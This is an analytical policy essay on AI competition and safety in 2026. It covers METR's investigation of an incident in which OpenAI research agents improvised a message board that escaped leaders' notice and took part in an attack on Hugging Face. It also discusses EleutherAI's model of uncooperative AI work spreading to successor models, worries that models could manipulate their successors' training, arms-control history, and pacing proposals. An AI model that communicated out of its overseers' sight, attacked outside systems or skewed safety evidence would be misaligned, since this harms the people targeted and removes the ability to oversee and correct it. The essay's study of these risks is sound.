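METR acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgment calls about drafting and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator who depends on invitations can inform the public but cannot enforce anything. According to The Decoder, METR has also called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

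The amount of material hindered METR as much as the terms did. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, one person working full time and reading 250 words a minute would need about 32 years to read them. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed METR, AI systems could process the same amount in just over three minutes.

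METR therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice, and the extra time helped. It learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent and not, as it had thought, a stage of a project.

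OpenAI doesn't attribute the incident to competition, and a company without rivals might also test models with fewer safeguards to see what they can do. But monitoring uses resources that a competitor could use for research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. If research that used to take 100 units of computing power now takes 120, a rival with the same chips and no monitoring has 20 percent more computing power for research. In Gan's model, where quadrupling the computing power doubles the pace, that rival would advance about 10 percent faster.

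OpenAI nevertheless accepted this drawback and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. So a serious incident can outweigh the pressure to race, at least for a while.

### How organizations get used to danger

Safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organization's daily work as moving around within three limits. Past one limit the organization goes bankrupt, past another its staff have more work than they can handle, and past the last its operations are no longer safe. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work toward the safety limit. People can easily notice money and effort every day, but they may not notice the safety limit until they have crossed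 it.

Backup safeguards can hide this drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100, so all three fail together one time in a million. If staff neglect one until it no longer works, the chance of all three failing rises to one in 10,000, and if they neglect two, it rises to one in 100. On an ordinary day, the plant runs the same in all three cases.

Rasmussen thought that this kind of drift, under competitive cost pressure, led to disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal and the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge. He also noted that technology was changing faster than management, and much faster than the law.

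In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a related process at NASA, involving the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas wouldn't damage the seals, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981. They analyzed it, judged the remaining safety margin sufficient and kept flying. When they found more damage after later flights, they widened the range they considered acceptable. In January 1986, a seal failed after a very cold night, and all seven people aboard *Challenger* died.

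Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each time people depart from the original standard and escape harm, they become more willing to treat the departure as normal. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, which allowed each small departure. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would still have been 38 percent.

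Parts of the OpenAI incident look similar. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or realize how much the agents were communicating, so they couldn't have come to accept the danger. Their case is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, where the way an organization divides its work keeps information from the people who need it.

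The comparison with AI is weak in other ways too. The shuttle kept flying with much the same design, while AI developers replace their models every few months. A safe release therefore provides even less evidence about the next one than a safe shuttle flight did, but there is also no stable standard for practice to gradually depart from. Rasmussen assumes a safety limit, and nobody knows where that limit lies for frontier AI or how far it moves with each new model. Fudenberg and Koh take a similar threshold as given in their model.

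NASA competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, but the shuttle program was also under budget and schedule pressure. So even if AI companies were normalizing danger, that alone wouldn't prove that a race had caused it. The best-documented changes at AI companies were also made openly. Anthropic published its new policy with its reasons, whereas the people in Vaughan's account didn't think they were lowering their standards.

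### When each model helps build the next

Gaps in oversight can carry over directly when developers use one model to build another. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems inside AI companies may have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence used to judge their safety. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's research model might have influenced later products, for example by producing training data for them.

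Faults can accumulate without any manipulation. Suppose each model inherits the faults its predecessor still had and adds 10 new ones, and testers then remove half. The first model is left with 5 faults and the second with 7.5, and the number eventually levels off at 10. If testers remove only a fifth in each round, it levels off at 40, four times as many.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, developed this idea much further in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026). Its model divides the work AI does to build future AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation. Uncooperative work makes the next generation harder to oversee and more likely to pass on the same tendency. The model starts with 5 percent of the work in the uncooperative pool and tracks how that share changes as AI does more of the research. It measures time in doublings of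 AI labor instead of years.

The central relation can be written as

new uncooperative work = (1 − f) × (L + k × u).

Here u is the current uncooperative share, and k is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. L stands for leakage, the uncooperative behavior that people and cooperative AI produce by accident. The last term, f, is the fraction of misbehavior that developers have noticed and fixed, so it cannot exceed the fraction they have noticed.

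People and cooperative AI build better monitoring, which raises f and keeps u down. Uncooperative AI finds ways to avoid detection, which lowers f and lets u grow. As AI labor expands, there is also more activity to watch and it becomes less familiar, so observation gets harder even if no system tries to hide anything. If the uncooperative share grows, less AI labor is left to improve the monitors.

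With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25 percent. The group treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| About half as much leakage from AI | About 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 30% less well | About 10% |
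| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehavior passes itself on | About 1.5% |

Faster repairs have limited value in the model. In the long run, the fraction of observed problems that developers have fixed is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the speed of repair. The central estimate for ρ is 1.27, which gives 56 percent. A sixfold increase in ρ raises this to 88 percent, and further increases add little. Even extremely fast repairs can't bring the uncooperative share below about 8 percent, because some misbehavior still goes unnoticed.

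In the central case, AI labor catches up with human labor after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years later, with no dramatic event at either point. When EleutherAI varied its uncertain estimates at random, 35 percent of the simulated futures ended well. That figure was 60 percent among futures where observed misbehavior was no higher than today when AI labor matched human labor, and 29 percent where it was higher. Low observed misbehavior still doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because for every good path there was a bad one whose observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of it.

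The model's most important assumption is that all misbehavior by AI tends to reproduce itself in later models. EleutherAI accepts that this isn't true today but expects it to become closer to true. The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on this assumption. The model also keeps leakage constant, although better training methods could reduce it, and assumes that companies and governments don't respond as problems grow. OpenAI's actions after the Hugging Face incident show that companies sometimes do. EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept for an early warning system. One of the model's predictions found support in Anthropic's published evaluations, where newer tests revealed more misbehavior in the same AI system.

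The model doesn't include rivalry, but rivalry could affect how much developers monitor. A race that sped up AI labor and monitoring equally would lead to the same shares sooner, leaving people less time to react. If developers monitored less in order to move faster, the uncooperative share would end up higher. The model can be used to estimate how much harm that would do, but not to predict whether developers would monitor less.

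### Can rivals pull each other upward?

Competitors can copy good practices as well as bad ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract job candidates, customers and favorable press, so rivals have reason to match them. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this.

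This can work through the same incentives that produce a trap. Suppose a safety practice lowers a company's payoff by 2 points, but a company that has it takes 3 points' worth of recruits and customers from a rival that doesn't. Company A's payoff is listed first.

| | B skips the practice | B adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| A skips the practice | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A adopts it | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each company does better by adopting the practice, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and end up 2 points worse off than if neither had, while the public gets safer AI. If the practice cost 4 points instead, neither would adopt it. The race to the top can therefore spread precautions that cost less than the recruits and customers they bring in are worth.

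Those people also have to know about the precautions. A published policy can impress a job candidate, but the candidate can't check whether a company runs its monitors on internal tests.

Amodei's evidence comes mostly from his own experience, and the theory reflects well on the company he heads. The spread of safety policies fits the theory. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. But the British government had also asked leading AI companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November, so copying may not fully explain the spread.

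He also admits to "a real tension", because the race to the top works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the testing example, suppose that without a safety-minded leader, capability would double every 4.5 months and testing capacity every 9. After two years, the ratio of capability to testing capacity would have grown 6.3-fold. If the leader makes both grow 12.5 percent faster, the doubling times become 4 and 8 months, and the ratio grows eightfold, so the gap widens more even though the leader helps safety as much as capability. To keep the ratio's growth at 6.3-fold, the leader would have to get testing capacity to double every 7.2 months.

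Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, thinks the company has probably got this balance wrong. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that he left about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He thinks people who believe their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify giving up safety principles to stay there.

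Zarkesh sees this in Anthropic's history. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on capabilities at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. His examples of weakened safety policies include Anthropic dropping its promise to pause alone under certain conditions. They also include its decision to keep offering zero data retention, which it had planned to end. Under that arrangement, the company doesn't store a customer's exchanges with its models.

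Zarkesh also describes an incentive to think badly of competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead, so its own speed would be harder to justify if it trusted its rivals more. This distrust can persist even when rivals become more careful, and it makes joint restraint harder. He argues that it also weakens Anthropic's power to lead by example (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026).

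As an insider, Zarkesh can describe how people at Anthropic reasoned, but his letter doesn't measure the company's effect on its rivals. He also credits Anthropic with useful safety research, support for regulation and costly steps such as bringing in outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment.

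Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but Zarkesh finds the company's overall effect hard to justify. Deciding between them would require estimating how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic and how carefully other companies would have tested it, and neither gives such an estimate.

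## What can stop the ratchet, and how have the attempts fared?

A company that leads by example leaves its rivals free to keep racing. Governments have sometimes gone further and agreed on limits on themselves. Such an agreement can stop its members from adding to what they have, and it can also get them to destroy or withdraw what they already use. Erasing the knowledge behind a technology is much harder. The Tokugawa shoguns nearly managed it with guns inside Japan, but none of the three arms agreements below did.

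### Battleships, warheads and germs

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably pay for them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they joined France and Italy in capping the total weight of their capital ships, the largest warships of the time. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new capital ships for ten years. The navies scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built.

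The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government told the others the size of every new ship and when work on it began. Cheating on a large scale would have been hard, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign naval officers could watch. The limits on battleships largely held, but navies turned to cruisers, since the treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number. Britain, the United States and Japan closed that gap in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty lapsed two years later. In 1937 Japan began to build the *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed for a battleship.

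Naval engineers had kept learning throughout. The United States and Japan even converted some of the hulls they would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, the type of ship that later made the battleship obsolete.

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. They froze the number of launchers, and each side counted the other's by satellite and promised not to hide its own. They did not limit warheads, and each then fitted more of them to its missiles. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' rounded estimates of the warheads in each military stockpile.

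| | 1972 | 1986 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27,000 | 23,000 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 14,000 | 40,000 | 4,300 |

The deepest cuts came after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy weapons and let inspectors watch. They eliminated 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty. A 1991 treaty limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and its 2010 successor, New START, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads. The end of the Cold War also contributed to the cuts by removing much of the reason to compete. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, the treaty expired in February 2026, and both countries still know how to build the weapons they dismantled.

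The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is stricter on paper because it bans its members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. But it has no inspectors, and a country that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed such weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

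Ken Alibek, once deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were also secretly developing biological weapons. The United States had given up its program in 1969, but without inspections, neither side could prove its restraint to the other. The Soviet program grew despite the ban on these weapons.

A limit on AI could run into the problems of all three agreements. A satellite can spot a large data center about as easily as a missile silo, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a stronger model or answering customers' questions. In that respect, a data center is more like a laboratory that can make either vaccines or weapons. Developers could also respond as the navies did with cruisers. If governments froze the computing power each developer may use for training, but better algorithms tripled what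 developers get out of it each year, the effective amount would still grow ninefold in two years.

### A petition and an essay

The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI began on July 28, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers called on the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signers had passed 1,200 by the next day.

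The signers asked only for the means to slow down if it became necessary. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios (2026), and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reviewed their case and found good evidence that AI research was on its way to full automation, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It still favored some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

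By early September, the warnings were stronger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He pointed to AI's growing role in building AI and to the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

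Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way. Studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models have enough in common with the dangerous ones to make research on them worthwhile, and he argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, too, delay helps only if safety researchers learn something in the meantime.

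His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

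Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but evaluators don't slow a company down. The pacing depends on the two agreements, and Anthropic can't bring about either alone.

### Rivals agree and others object

Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had said they agreed. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the companies still seemed to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, so executives could see that investors disliked the idea of a slowdown. But Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

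President Trump resisted calls for new AI safety rules, promised not to "stifle" the technology and said the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, accused the companies of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competitors.

Chinese commentators made much the same accusation in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, said the leaders were trying to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for others. He noted that the message suited Anthropic's share sale well, because the company could present any slowdown in revenue growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University expected tests and audits to slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, which can absorb the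 cost.

Another complaint concerned China. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to accept limits on how fast it developed AI. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics, saw this as an attempt to preserve America's advantage in the name of safety. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance of AI.

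The newspaper's choice of experts isn't neutral, but their complaint about China's position has a precedent. In 1922, Japan accepted a treaty that limited its navy to three fifths the size of the American one, and Japanese resentment of that ratio helped end the treaty. A limit that locks in the current ranking gives those ranked lower a reason to abandon it once they can.

### What the White House accord requires

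On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

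- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team makes sure that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
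- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but that they would take the steps regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also sets no penalties.

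Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a range of new products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

The accord addresses the failure at OpenAI better than it addresses the race. An internal team that checks whether monitoring works might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

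The executives had come to Washington after warning that AI was advancing too fast, yet the accord places no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Each developer can still choose how much computing power to put into research, so it gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits can make development safer at a given speed, but the developers in the model offset part of that gain by going faster.

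Gan's verdict concerns incentives, and the model can't show how well the audits themselves will work. Outsiders may find that hard to judge too, because the companies don't have to publish the results. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that the accord also sets aside no computing power for safety research and leaves open whether any extra should come from customers or from work on capabilities. Developers don't yet keep the accounts that an auditor would need to check how they divide their computing power.

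### From October to December

Anthropic let the first evaluators in soon afterward. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

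This is better access than METR's investigators had at OpenAI in August. Redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

Governments took a smaller step in September, when the White House announced during a Chinese state visit that it would set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his second essay, in November.

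In that essay he proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would miss its benefits.

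*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, none of which was law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
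| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions by models, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government set a common limit on speed. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a ban on AI models that exceed human capabilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

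### Has any developer slowed down?

By early December, nobody had shown a measurable slowdown at any developer. OpenAI showed the clearest sign of restraint when it paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios reports. It still released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run. But according to a September Wall Street Journal report cited by Global Times, Anthropic hadn't paused or slowed its own work while its chief executive urged the industry to do so.

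METR's measurements can't settle the question yet. Its estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months appeared on November 20, ten weeks after Amodei's first essay. Over ten weeks, horizons grow by about 55 percent at that rate and by about 25 percent if they double every seven months, so the slower rate would leave new models with horizons about a fifth shorter. METR's estimates for individual models are far too uncertain to reveal a difference that small. Models released that autumn had also been in development for some time.

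Spending on chips is ambiguous too. Global Times lists Anthropic's recent commitments, which include $35 billion to Lambda, $45 billion to Nscale and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. These suggest that Anthropic doesn't expect to shrink, but a company could slow its research and still need more chips to serve its customers. In Gan's model of pacing, the computing power that developers don't use for research goes to customers.

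The most direct evidence of restraint would be the monthly share of computing power that each developer puts into capability research. If that share fell at every leading company while total computing power at each grew at its usual rate, outsiders would have good reason to believe that the companies were holding back. Companies don't yet keep the accounts needed to produce these figures.

### What each remedy would change

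A common speed limit acts on the trap directly, because nobody can get ahead by hurrying, but speed is hard to define. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* suggests setting shares of computing power that change once AI reaches an observable milestone. Regulators would then have to distinguish research from serving customers, which is difficult when a company does both at once by training new models on its current model's answers to customers.

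A speed limit also makes cheating more rewarding. Gan notes that when everyone else keeps to the agreed pace, a developer that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning the prize. Without inspection, a speed limit could therefore be broken in secret, as the Biological Weapons Convention was.

Outside inspection lets competitors learn about each other but doesn't change what they gain from speed, so it could lead to joint restraint in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, evaluators would have to report how fast each company is moving, but the accord requires its auditors to assess only whether each company's safety controls work.

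Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies they work in. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have a desk inside the bank because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators without that backing would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop a huge accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since many would eventually apply for a job at the company if they earned a fifth of what the employees around them earn.

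Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, which answers part of this criticism, but the company could still end the arrangement. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would come closer to Karpf's bank supervisors, if the agency could pay them enough to stay.

Sharing the prize would reduce the reward for winning. Suppose Gan's three developers agreed to split half of the commercial prize equally, whoever won it. The part of their total stake that depends on speed would fall from 50 to 25 percent. Gan's results for a prize of that size imply that each would use about 8 percent of its computing power for research instead of 50 percent. The takeoff period would last 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

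None of the 2026 measures includes such a deal, and it would be hard to arrange. A company that expects to win has the least reason to sign, and a foreign developer that stayed out could keep its whole prize. Courts might also see competitors who share their profits as a cartel. A tax on very large profits is more realistic, since a government could impose it on all companies under its jurisdiction. But the tax would have the same effect as the deal in the model only if the government returned the revenue to the companies in equal parts. If the government kept the revenue, the prize would shrink, but the companies would also have less to lose in a catastrophe.

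Liability addresses the hazard externality by making developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to count danger to others as well as to themselves. That incentive is limited by how much a developer can pay. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose much more than its own value, so it expects to pay about $10 billion and has a financial reason to count only a tenth of the danger. Liability also depends on working courts, which might not survive a large enough catastrophe.

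*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls for AI companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Courts often consider an industry's usual practice when they decide what care was reasonable. If all developers cut the same corners, each could cite the others in its defense, so this standard might weaken as a race intensified. A rule that made developers pay for harm regardless of how careful they had been would avoid this problem. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think liability is necessary but not sufficient. That fits Gan's model, in which developers still rush to win the prize even when they take the full danger into account.

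Agreements between states matter because national rules don't bind other countries. A hotline between governments is useful if an AI system escapes and one government has to convince another that it hasn't launched an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile still grew about tenfold over the next 23 years.

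A real limit would require the United States and China to agree on what to restrict and how to check compliance. Rendall and colleagues argue that without cooperation between the two, humanity could lose the race to AI. They also find that only Washington has so far promoted the story of a race to superintelligence. If they are right, China may have less to give up than American officials assume, although it would be unlikely to accept a limit meant to keep it in second place.

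### Answering the critics

The charge that a joint slowdown protects the leading companies is partly right. If tests and audits cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on them, and a competitor with $200 million would spend half. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers until they approached the frontier, but those developers would then have to start paying just as they became serious rivals. A speed limit would also preserve the current ranking, because a company that is behind can't overtake the others by moving at the same pace.

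A rule can help its supporters and still make everyone safer, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. So Sacks's suspicion about motives is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules, which is Karpf's main concern. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and would be open to revision if they got in the company's way. He would rather have the government set the terms and hold companies liable through bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

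Competition law is a different problem, because it is normally meant to prevent rival companies from agreeing to delay better products, which may hurt customers. Lawyers have warned that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan points to Department of Justice guidance under which some joint research ventures and work on common standards are assessed under the "rule of reason". Courts weigh the benefits of such an agreement against the harm instead of condemning it outright.

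Gan thinks an agreement on the pace of research should be separate from any agreement on prices or output, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Customers would get more computing power for existing AI models but wait longer for better ones, and the model can't show whether they would gain overall. A law that set the limit would largely avoid the legal risk, because companies would be obeying Congress instead of making a deal with each other.

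Others fear that American restraint would give China the lead. Amodei shares this fear but thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead if it keeps China from getting advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

How long the leader can slow down depends on the size of its lead. If Chinese developers were eight months behind and kept their pace, an eight-month American delay would use up the whole lead. The lead might last longer, because followers learn from the leader and would have less to copy if it slowed down. In Gan's baseline, even the best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months reduces risk only about 40 percent as much as the unrestricted common rule. Chinese models already made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the spring of 2026, according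 to Global Times, so a rule for American companies alone would also leave out a large share of the models people use.

Mowshowitz makes the opposite objection, that Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate". He thinks its race to the top also draws other companies into the race to superintelligence. In his view, Amodei has to believe that skilled engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposed legislation but doubts it is enough.

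Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot test that promise in advance. It also conflicts with Anthropic's own safety policy, in which the company argues against pausing unilaterally.
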